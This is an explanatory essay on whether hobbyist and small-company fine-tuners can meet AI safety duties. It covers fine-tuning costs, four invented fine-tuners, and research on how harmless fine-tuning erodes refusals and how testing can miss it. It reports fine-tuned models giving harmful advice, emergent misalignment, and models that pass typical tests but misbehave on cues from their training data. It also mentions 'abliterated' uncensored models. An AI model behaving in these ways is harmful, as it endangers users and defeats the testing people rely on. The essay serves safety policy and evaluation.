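# Can small fine-tuners bear duties for the safety of their models?

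## Who fine-tunes models, and what would a safety duty ask of them?

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a large model from scratch takes so much money and hardware that few organisations do it. Many more people fine-tune, which means taking a base model that somebody else has already trained at large scale and training it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning can produce a clinic's question-answering assistant or a chatbot that talks like a pirate.

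Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, even when nobody intends it. Lawmakers have so far aimed most of their model rules at base-model developers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, asked whether people who modify models should have duties too. Whether they could meet those duties depends a good deal on who they are, and many are individuals working alone in the evenings.

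### What happens in a fine-tuning run

Software trains a model by giving it a stretch of text, comparing the model's guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusting the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. A developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, then adds a shorter round of training that teaches the model to follow instructions but refuse some of them. Fine-tuners often start from the resulting model and apply much the same procedure to far less text, perhaps a few thousand sample conversations. The procedure does not identify the weights that matter for refusals or protect them from change.

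Many fine-tuners use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A model's weights are stored in large tables. One such table, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and learns two thin tables, B (4,096 rows by 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 4,096 columns). The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Training fewer numbers saves a lot of memory, because training software keeps extra working data for every number it adjusts. The add-on is a small file that people can share on its own.

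The computing needed to fine-tune a small model is cheap enough that almost anyone can afford it, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per weight per token. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That is 15 million tokens, which take about 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. A data-centre chip that sustains 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second finishes in an hour and rents for a few dollars an hour. By the same rule, training the base model on 15 trillion tokens would take a million times as much arithmetic. A whole fine-tuning project costs more than a few dollars, because the first run rarely comes out right and preparing the data can take weeks.

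Williams and colleagues give a much looser figure, citing a 2023 analysis by Tom Davidson and colleagues that says fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, fine-tuning could therefore cost up to $1 million. That fairly describes what a company spends on a serious upgrade to a leading model, but it is little help in estimating what a hobbyist spends.

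How fine-tuners access the model matters as much as the price. Some developers release open weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can download, run and alter. The developer has no practical way to recall them. Open weights are not the same as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data. A fine-tuner can therefore have all of a model's weights without knowing what its developer taught it to refuse, or how.

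The alternative is hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads data, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result through the provider's service. The provider keeps the weights and can see the data, so it may notice problems. The customer can only send queries to the model. Williams and colleagues point out that someone who has the weights may be better placed to find and fix a problem.

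### Who does it, and how many models there are

Williams and colleagues describe fine-tuners ranging from individuals and academic researchers to startups and multinationals, including some malicious actors. Their examples include Meditron, a medical model built on Meta's Llama, and Agentforce, a business product from Salesforce. The reasons for fine-tuning are mostly ordinary. Base-model developers lack the staff and sector knowledge to adapt their models to every trade, so others do it. Some people fine-tune to get a particular tone, to test a research idea, or for fun.

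Most of the public activity happens on Hugging Face, the largest site for uploading and downloading models. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and verified accounts at over 30% of Fortune 500 companies. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the download histories of 851,000 models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They found that independent and unaffiliated developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to roughly 37%. Much of the work of these individuals and small collectives is adapting, compressing and reposting other people's base models. So a lot of the models that ordinary users run were adapted, compressed or reposted by someone with no compliance department.

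Williams and colleagues cited a count of over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, already a large number to regulate. By late October 2026, the count on the site's *Models* page had more than tripled to 3,192,960.

The share of these that are derivative models, meaning altered versions of a base model, is hard to establish because it depends on what uploaders declare and what counts as a derivative. In the spring, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reported that in August Hugging Face counted 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. By December, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

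Constellation Research quotes the August report as giving Google's models 82,506 derivatives and Qwen 2.6 times Meta's total, which would put Meta near 58,000. Those three families add up to roughly 290,000 derivatives, about a tenth of the 2.96 million models then on the hub. The real share of derivatives must be higher, since this crude estimate leaves out every other family and every upload whose author named no parent. But many derivatives are only quantised copies, made without any training by storing the same weights at lower precision so that they fit on a smaller machine.

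Fine-tuned models are built on a much smaller number of base models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* looked only at derivatives with more than five downloads, to screen out abandoned experiments, and found them concentrated on the models of five organisations: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. Any rule has to deal with both a few large developers and a very large number of fine-tuners.

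Most of these models are rarely downloaded. Hugging Face's summer figures, which the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), show that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5%, or about 44,000 models, received 99.2% of all downloads. The spring survey put only about half of models below 200. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the two surveys must have counted differently. The summer survey is newer and more exact, but both show that a small share of models gets nearly all the downloads.

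Many of the most popular models would also be odd targets for a safety duty. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that one model had 9.1% of the downloads in a July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models. That model is a small tool that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines, so it does not answer requests and cannot refuse them.

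A low download count is only weak evidence of low risk, though. TNW notes that the hub's numbers leave out models that companies run privately or offer through their own services, so a widely used fine-tuned model may not appear there at all. A determined person could also do harm with a single downloaded copy. Limiting a safety duty to popular uploads would therefore miss some risky models, although a duty on every upload would mostly cover models that nobody uses.

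### Four invented fine-tuners

The same duty can be trivial for one small fine-tuner and impossible for another, as the following four hypothetical cases illustrate.

Fine-tuner A is a hobbyist who likes interactive fiction. A uses a home graphics card to train a LoRA add-on for an open-weight, 8-billion-parameter model on role-play dialogues, then uploads the result under a pseudonym. A doesn't know who runs it after that.

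Fine-tuner B is a five-person startup that sells a health assistant with 50,000 users. It has no safety specialist. B's model runs on rented servers and may never appear on a hub. B earns money, keeps logs of conversations and can switch the product off.

Fine-tuner C is a university lab that publishes a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, so that others can reproduce the experiment in its paper. The lab is used to running evaluations, but the student who trained the model will probably leave within two years, and nobody has the job of looking after the model once the paper is out.

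Fine-tuner D uploads anonymously and removes safeguards on purpose. Some people who do this want a model that will write grim fiction or discuss malware without refusing. Others have worse aims, but the same file can serve both groups. Models like D's are fairly popular. Of the thirty models trending on Hugging Face in late October 2026, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names ("abliteration" is a way of editing the weights to suppress refusals). One of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, was listed with 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's own release.

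### Six kinds of duty

Williams and colleagues list six types of obligation that a law could place on people who modify models. They would impose duties only on those whose changes raise risk to an unacceptable level, and only where a duty would meaningfully reduce that risk. They expect regulation of base-model developers to be needed first. They also concede that verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because the causal link is hard to prove. The list is still useful, though a five-person company would see these obligations quite differently from a government ministry.

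Registration means identifying yourself to an authority. In their example, anyone planning to modify a base model above some compute threshold would have to register. The threshold applies to the compute used for the base model, not the modification, so a person who spends three dollars adapting a very large model has to register, while a firm that spends thousands on a small one does not. B or C would only have to fill in an online form, but A would also have to give up the pseudonym. The authority may have the harder job, because the hub gained about 530,000 models in the first seven months of 2026, or some 2,500 a day, and registering even a modest fraction of them would mean processing many forms.

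A documentation duty would require the fine-tuner to update the model card, the page that describes a published model, to cover what changed. Someone who kept notes can write down the base model, data, settings and intended use in an afternoon. Williams and colleagues suggest that fine-tuners add to the base-model developer's documents rather than write new ones, which is sensible and keeps the work small. However, the new card can then be no better than the old one on anything that happened before fine-tuning.

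Testing is much harder. One example is producing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. This is specialist work, and it is hard to picture A doing it. A simpler test would be to give the model a public set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the refusals. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can probably do this. Williams and colleagues also suggest a middle option, in which the fine-tuner shows only that the modified model stays within the bounds of the base-model developer's safety case. This works if the developer has written one and lets people read it.

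A safeguards duty would require new protections, such as further safety training, where the fine-tuner has altered the original ones. A team that has not tested its model does not know whether the duty applies, so in practice the duty also requires testing. A and B also have different remedies available. B can screen its assistant's inputs and outputs with a separate guard model, but A publishes only weights, and whoever downloads them can leave out any filter that A recommends.

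A reporting duty would require fine-tuners to monitor the modified model and report safety incidents to the authority, the base-model developer or both. B has logs and could do this, but someone would have to read them, and they contain people's health questions. A and C have given away their models as files that run on other people's computers, so they can do little more than forward any complaints that appear in the comments.

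The last duty is to have internal policies, such as a written account of how the developer intends to comply with copyright law. A five-person team can meet it by adapting a template. A hobbyist would be the only reader of such a policy, and I doubt that writing it would make anyone safer.

 

Nearly everything above is meant to prevent accidents, but the concern with D is deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues note that duties for the two will look different. D could easily meet the humble version of the testing duty, having very likely run the same harmful requests to check that the model refuses none of them. But D has no wish to comply, and a regulator would have no address to write to.

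## Would a well-meaning fine-tuner know that safety had been lost?

Fine-tuner D removes safeguards on purpose, but A or B could unintentionally release a model that refuses less than the one they started with, and might never notice. How much a safety duty can fairly require of them depends partly on whether they could have foreseen this.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Some of the text that a base model learns from explains how to write malware or run a scam. A shorter round of safety training then pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights until the model refuses. This changes how the model responds to such requests without deleting what it learned about malware. The change also seems to depend on a small part of the network. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which altering a particular 3% of the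 weights wrecked a model's safety, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

Then the fine-tuner's run begins. The software adjusts the weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(answer | question)

The sum in L covers only the fine-tuner's own examples. Suppose A trains on 10,000 role-play dialogues, and the chance that the model refuses to write a phishing email falls from 99% to 30% during training. This drop doesn't change L, because no phishing request appears in the sum, so nothing in the training pushes the refusal rate back up. Such a drop may well happen, since the model uses the same weights for role-play and refusals, and nearly every example A supplies shows it complying with the user.

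Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared the internal signals of a safety-trained model before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The signal for refusing remained, but the signal for complying was now stronger. When the researchers forced the fine-tuned model to begin its answers with an apology, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no change to the weights. A version with less safety training improved less, from 85.7% to 34.9%. The models had apparently kept much of their ability to recognise harmful requests but had stopped acting on it.

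It is odd that fine-tuning damages safety so easily, because a random change to a model's billions of weights would almost entirely miss the few directions that matter for safety. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning often misses them too at first, but that the direction of training changes as the weights move and can bend towards the sensitive ones. On their assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that movement, so early damage grows at least as fast as t⁴. At that rate, doubling a short run would multiply the damage by sixteen. They call the decline inevitable, but that is true only where their conditions hold, and one condition is that training does bend towards the sensitive directions. They did not calculate this bend for real models because it would have taken too much compute. If they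 are roughly right, a short trial run that looks safe is poor evidence that a longer one will be.

### How much safety goes missing

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering eleven kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, and counted the answers that scored 5. Then they fine-tuned two models on popular, harmless datasets, going through each once.

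Training on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on Dolly, a similar collection, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% on Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% on Dolly, and from 0% to 18.8% on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Carelessness did not cause the increases in Llama, since its training followed the officially recommended settings, although higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers.

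Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five passes over just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

Researchers have looked for warning signs in the fine-tuning data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that safeguards break more easily when this data resembles the data used for safety training. They trained some versions of Llama 2 on safety examples that resembled a later task and others on examples that did not, then fine-tuned them all on that task. Similar safety data usually left the model less safe, by up to 10.33 percentage points. With 5,000 safety examples and Alpaca as the task, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 44.7% harmful answers with similar safety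 data and 39.7% with dissimilar data. But both versions had started near 7%, so most of the loss occurred even with dissimilar data. With 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse than the similar one.

A fine-tuner could hardly use this finding, because developers rarely publish their safety data. Hsiung and colleagues advise developers to keep that data confidential, since an attacker could exploit it, and suggest that providers of hosted fine-tuning do the comparison instead.

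Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) offer a newer explanation in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They argue that models learn to refuse by a habit detached from the content of the request, which makes it easy to overwrite. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests opened with the words "I cannot provide information", and models learned a stock refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence. One Mistral model answered only 0.06% of harmful requests after safety training, but 75.4% after further training on Alpaca. When the safety training favoured more natural and helpful answers, the final figure was still 71.3%. The explanation may be right, but the remedy is weak so far, and the near-perfect starting score did not predict how much safety would survive.

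The choice of base model can matter more than anything the fine-tuner does. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on the same 100 school maths problems and scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B's barely changed, going from 1.11 to 1.10. Someone building a maths tutor would have had no obvious way to tell beforehand which result to expect.

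Some fine-tuned models become safer. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of training all the weights, 100 Alpaca examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 2.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 7.3% to 4.5%. This is encouraging for hobbyists, many of whom use LoRA. But with 5,000 examples, Qwen's rate rose to only 9.1%, while Llama's reached 44.8%. A's project, which uses an 8-billion-parameter model and thousands of dialogues, looks more like the 5,000-example runs.

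### Why ordinary testing misses it

B will certainly test the health assistant before launch, but mostly with health questions. The results that Guo and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA show what a team can miss by measuring only whether a model is good at its job:

| Measure | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
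| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 83.7% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% | 83.7% | 76.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

A team building a tool that answers questions about documents would care most about a benchmark like BoolQ, and would see its score improve steadily. The other two scores fell, but the team might attribute that to specialisation, and would have no reason to infer from either drop that harmful answers had risen sevenfold. The damage from full fine-tuning is harder to miss, because 100 examples cut the MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, which should worry anyone who checked.

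Trying the product on real users may not help much either. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 2,000 contains a seriously harmful request. A pilot of 500 conversations would then have a 78% chance of containing none. If B's 50,000 users later had one conversation each, about 25 of those conversations would include such a request.

Screening the training data for harmful content may not reveal the problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples that erode safety can slip past filters that catch openly toxic ones. A few spot checks could also mislead. Qi and colleagues found that safety fell unevenly, with malware and fraud among the worst-affected categories, so a tester who asked about something else might see more refusals and stop testing.

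### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

In the examples so far, fine-tuning has only made the model more willing to do what a malicious user asks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o only on computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

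The security holes alone were not enough to cause this. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). That study traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity, a sort of bad persona, that exists in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rejected the idea of a persona and found no single direction of misalignment that carried over between models. The difficulty for a fine-tuner is that two datasets containing the same code can have very different effects.

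Domingues and colleagues measured how common the effect is by training eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause it. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible rise, so a model that went from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's score may be low partly because LoRA reached less of that model's unusual architecture. General ability barely changed in six of the eight models, so a fine-tuner would not have noticed the problem in those models from a drop in competence.

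Training on the same prompts with good answers produced scores near zero, which is reassuring for B if B's medical data is accurate. If it isn't, the harm may extend beyond wrong medical answers. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, LoRA training on bad medical advice raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on unrelated harmful requests from 1.24 to 3.92, compared with 4.55 for training on openly harmful examples.

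Fine-tuning on data with no errors can apparently cause misalignment too. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on aesthetic preferences and on toilet humour, and classed 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. An earlier study had reported 4.01% for models trained on insecure code. These rates come from only eight questions, and Gupta and colleagues warn that such figures change with the choice of judge and threshold. If the finding holds, this kind of misalignment is the hardest to foresee, because nobody reviewing a file of art preferences would think to look for danger.

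A fine-tuner who tests for emergent misalignment may still miss it. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask, yet Domingues and colleagues measured a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found models that behaved well in typical tests but badly when the prompt contained cues from the training data. Mixing in harmless data, which seems a sensible precaution, sometimes hid the problem in this way instead of removing it. A product's prompts often resemble its training data, so B's customers could unknowingly supply those cues. B would do better to write some test questions in the format of the training examples.

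Gentler training can help prevent misalignment, but the fine-tuner has to know that there is a reason to use it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models mastered their task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided much of the harm. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### What A and B could be expected to foresee

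Anyone who works with these models professionally should know that fine-tuning can damage safety. Qi and colleagues stated this in the title of a 2023 paper. Predicting whether a particular run will do so is much harder, even for specialists.

Some methods of prediction exist. Li and colleagues found that models behave worse on questions that lie closer to the training data in the base model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how it would score on particular questions afterwards. Springer and colleagues compare the change in weights with a map of the safety-sensitive directions. These methods all require technical skill and access to the model's internals, and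 customers of hosted fine-tuning don't have that access. The weight comparison also failed to give a clear signal for LoRA, the method that small fine-tuners are likely to choose.

It would therefore be unreasonable to blame B for failing to predict the loss, but fair to expect B to check for it. B sells health advice, has staff and revenue, and can test the model with the same harmful requests before and after training. Qi and colleagues imagine a school chatbot whose developer relies too much on the original model's safety and never rechecks it. A company selling to the public can avoid that mistake. But if a failure appears only when a customer's wording happens to match the training data, a five-person team that had run a decent set of tests could fairly say that it did not know.

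A has a better excuse. Someone who downloads a model that a large company has tested, and teaches it to tell stories, has little reason to think that its answers about explosives will change. A might even mistake the symptoms for success, since a fan of interactive fiction wants a villain who doesn't break character to refuse. In a deliberate attack, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten conversations in which it played an "absolutely obedient agent". None of the conversations contained anything toxic, but after ten passes through them the model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 0% to 87.3%. A hobbyist could write similar conversations in good faith. Until somebody tells A that this can happen, it is hard to say that A ought to have known.

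## What does it cost to test a fine-tuned model for safety?

Since A and B can't reliably predict whether a fine-tuning run will damage safety, they have to test the finished model. A hobbyist can run a rough test in an evening for a few dollars, while a thorough search for dangerous capabilities can cost millions of dollars a year. A law that required only "safety testing" could be read as requiring either.

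### Running the requests and grading the answers

In the simplest test, a script sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests, called a benchmark. Good benchmarks are free and fairly short. Qi and colleagues wrote one with 330 requests. The newer SORRY-Bench has 440, ten for each of 44 categories, from insults to unqualified medical advice.

Generating the answers costs very little. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the price of renting an H100, a common data-centre chip, at $2.82 an hour. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports on-demand rates from about $2 to $12 across sellers, mostly between $2 and $7. If an 8-billion-parameter model writes 2,000 tokens a second on one chip while answering many requests at once, 440 answers of 500 tokens each take under two minutes and cost about nine cents at $2.82 an hour.

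Testers usually use a judge model to classify each answer as harmful or not, based on the request and the answer. A small judge can run on the same rented chip at almost no extra cost, but a leading commercial model costs more. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the list price of Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At that price, each grade costs 0.75 cents if the instructions, request and answer total 1,000 tokens and the verdict is 100 tokens.

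The cheapest judges can miss too many serious failures to be much use to B. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) had judges of several sizes grade the same kind of Norwegian-language safety conversations and compared their verdicts with GPT-5's. A judge with 4 billion parameters passed, or marked as minor, 44% of the failures that GPT-5 rated serious. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time. GPT-5 can be wrong too, and it disagreed with itself in this way in 4% of cases.

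Judges also make errors on fine-tuned models that they don't make on ordinary ones. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. They also found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or judge. Someone at B therefore has to read a sample of the answers, and that person's time costs far more than the computing.

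### A budget for the health startup

Suppose B combines the 330 and 440 requests from the two public lists with 480 of its own about health, such as requests for dangerous doses or for help hiding an eating disorder, for a total of 1,250. B collects five answers to each request from the original model and five from the fine-tuned one, or 12,500 in all. At 500 tokens each, the answers total about 6.3 million tokens, which the rented chip can generate in just under an hour.

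The staff time is a reasonable guess of five days: one to set up the software, two to write the health requests, one to read 500 of the graded answers, and one to look into failures and write up the results. The nearest published hourly rates are for penetration testers, who break into computer systems to find their weaknesses. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports that they earn an average of $53.09 an hour and that testing firms charge $100 to $300. The budget below uses $100 to cover overheads as well as pay.

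| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | about 1 hour on an H100 | $3 |
| Grading with Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5 million tokens read, 1.25 million written | $94 |
| Staff time | 40 hours | $4,000 |
| Total | | $4,097 |

The fine-tuning run itself may cost far less. An hour on the same chip costs $2.82, so the first test costs about 1,450 times as much as a one-hour run. Hosted fine-tuning costs more but is still cheap. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on one dataset and $37.95 on another. The first test would cost more than 100 times the larger amount.

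Testing is less burdensome than these ratios make it look, because computing is the smallest cost in fine-tuning as well as in testing. If one employee spent three weeks preparing B's training data, that work cost $12,000 at the same hourly rate, and the first safety test adds about a third to that amount. Later tests are cheaper because B can reuse the requests and the software. A repeat that takes eight hours of staff time costs about $900. At that rate, a company that retrains its model every month would spend about $14,000 on testing in the first year.

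### What a clean result proves

A fine-tuned assistant that refuses every harmful request in a test might still fail occasionally, since a small sample can easily miss a rare failure. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 refusals in 300 trials rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

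Kaur (2026) applies this rule to safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The table shows what different numbers of clean answers would mean for a model that then answered a million similar questions. The generation and grading costs come from B's budget.

| Clean answers | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per million at that rate | Computing and grading |
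|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $23 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $231 |

The cost in the last row is low, but the 30,000 trials have to be independent, so B needs requests that really differ from one another. Writing 30,000 requests at two minutes each, the rate assumed for the health requests, would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000. A language model could write them in an afternoon, but it would tend to produce many variations on a few themes.

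Repeated or similar requests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers in each group of related trials and ρ measures how alike the answers in a group are. B has 6,250 answers from its fine-tuned model, in groups of five answers to the same request. If ρ is 0.8, they are equivalent to only about 1,490 independent trials, and finding no failures would leave open a failure rate of up to 0.2%, rather than the 0.05% that 3/n gives for 6,250. The correction is approximate, but B should not claim to have run 6,250 independent tests.

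The number of harmful answers that a 0.2% failure rate produces depends on what people ask. The rule covers only questions like those in the test, and few of B's customers will ask for lethal doses. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a seriously harmful request, as in the earlier illustration, a million conversations contain 500 such requests, and a 0.2% failure rate means about one harmful answer. The 10,000 failures in the table's first row would apply if B had tested 300 ordinary health questions and the assistant then got 1% of such questions dangerously wrong.

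Most benchmarks use test requests that don't match real ones well. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. B can improve the match after launch by adding requests from its own logs, if its privacy promises to customers allow that.

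Tests will also find zero failures less often than this discussion implies. The Llama model that Guo and colleagues studied answered 6.2% of harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so B will more often be comparing two failure rates. A large change is easy to see with 100 requests. For example, a rise from 6.2% to 44.8%, the worst LoRA result they found for that model, would show up as roughly 6 failures before fine-tuning and 45 after, and the whole comparison would cost less than two dollars in computing and grading. Detecting a small change is much harder. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 3,679 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one.

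### How much the answer depends on luck

B's budget allows five answers per request because a single answer can be misleading. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers to each request from each model. The runs differed in temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and in the random seed, a number that determines which random choices the software makes. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received different verdicts across runs, such as a refusal in one and a partial answer in another. Verdicts on requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable.

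Temperature affects how many answers a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the model's usual verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. B runs its own servers, so it can fix a low temperature and test at that setting. A publishes the weights, so anyone who downloads them can choose any temperature.

Training adds further randomness, which Fraser and colleagues studied. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, which Qi and colleagues had also used, and cut Alpaca to 14,624 examples to match Dolly. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained five versions that differed only in the random seed, and saved each version after each of five passes through the data. With a further experiment on Llama, this produced 150 checkpoints. They gave the models SORRY-Bench's 440 requests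 at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and used the benchmark's judge to count how many requests each model fulfilled.

Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in all four combinations, so the main effect did not depend on luck, but its measured size did. In the most extreme case, Llama trained for four passes over Dolly fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap comes from the test rather than the training. If the model had about a 77% chance of fulfilling each request, independently of the others, the results of five tests of 440 requests would typically span 4 or 5 percentage points by chance alone. That would account for about half the gap. Because this gap is the largest in the study, it probably overstates the variation a typical fine-tuner would see.

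Testing one unchanged model five times also gave varying scores, and the scores of fine-tuned models varied more than those of the originals. Raising the temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one version could have concluded the opposite.

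In the further experiment, Fraser and colleagues tested whether the training procedure itself was making the model more harmful. They kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but replaced the answers with ones that Llama had written, then trained Llama on those. Harmfulness rose much less, which suggests that most of the increase comes from new content or a new style in the training data. B therefore can't assume that a training procedure that was safe on last year's data will be safe on this year's.

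They also found that counting refusals gives little information about how bad the other answers are. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one model produced a harmless remark about the economy and another produced a string of abuse, but the judge counted both as failures. When they asked one Llama model twice to attack Asian students, it scolded the user once and wrote xenophobic abuse the other time.

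Fraser and colleagues conclude that researchers need several runs despite the cost. For B the extra cost is modest. Training five versions of the assistant and testing each one alongside the original would produce 37,500 answers instead of 12,500. Computing and grading would cost about $300, and there would be three times as much to read. But B releases only one version, so it can just test that one properly. The finding matters more when B retrains, because a good result for the March model is weak evidence about the April model, even if B uses the same settings.

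Customers of hosted fine-tuning may get some testing included in the price. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI, and the resulting models were less harmful than the original. According to the service's log, OpenAI checked each new model against its usage policies before releasing it. But a provider can mistake a safety test for misuse. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark questions on that subject, and they had to finish the work without those questions.

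### Hiring people or agents to attack the model

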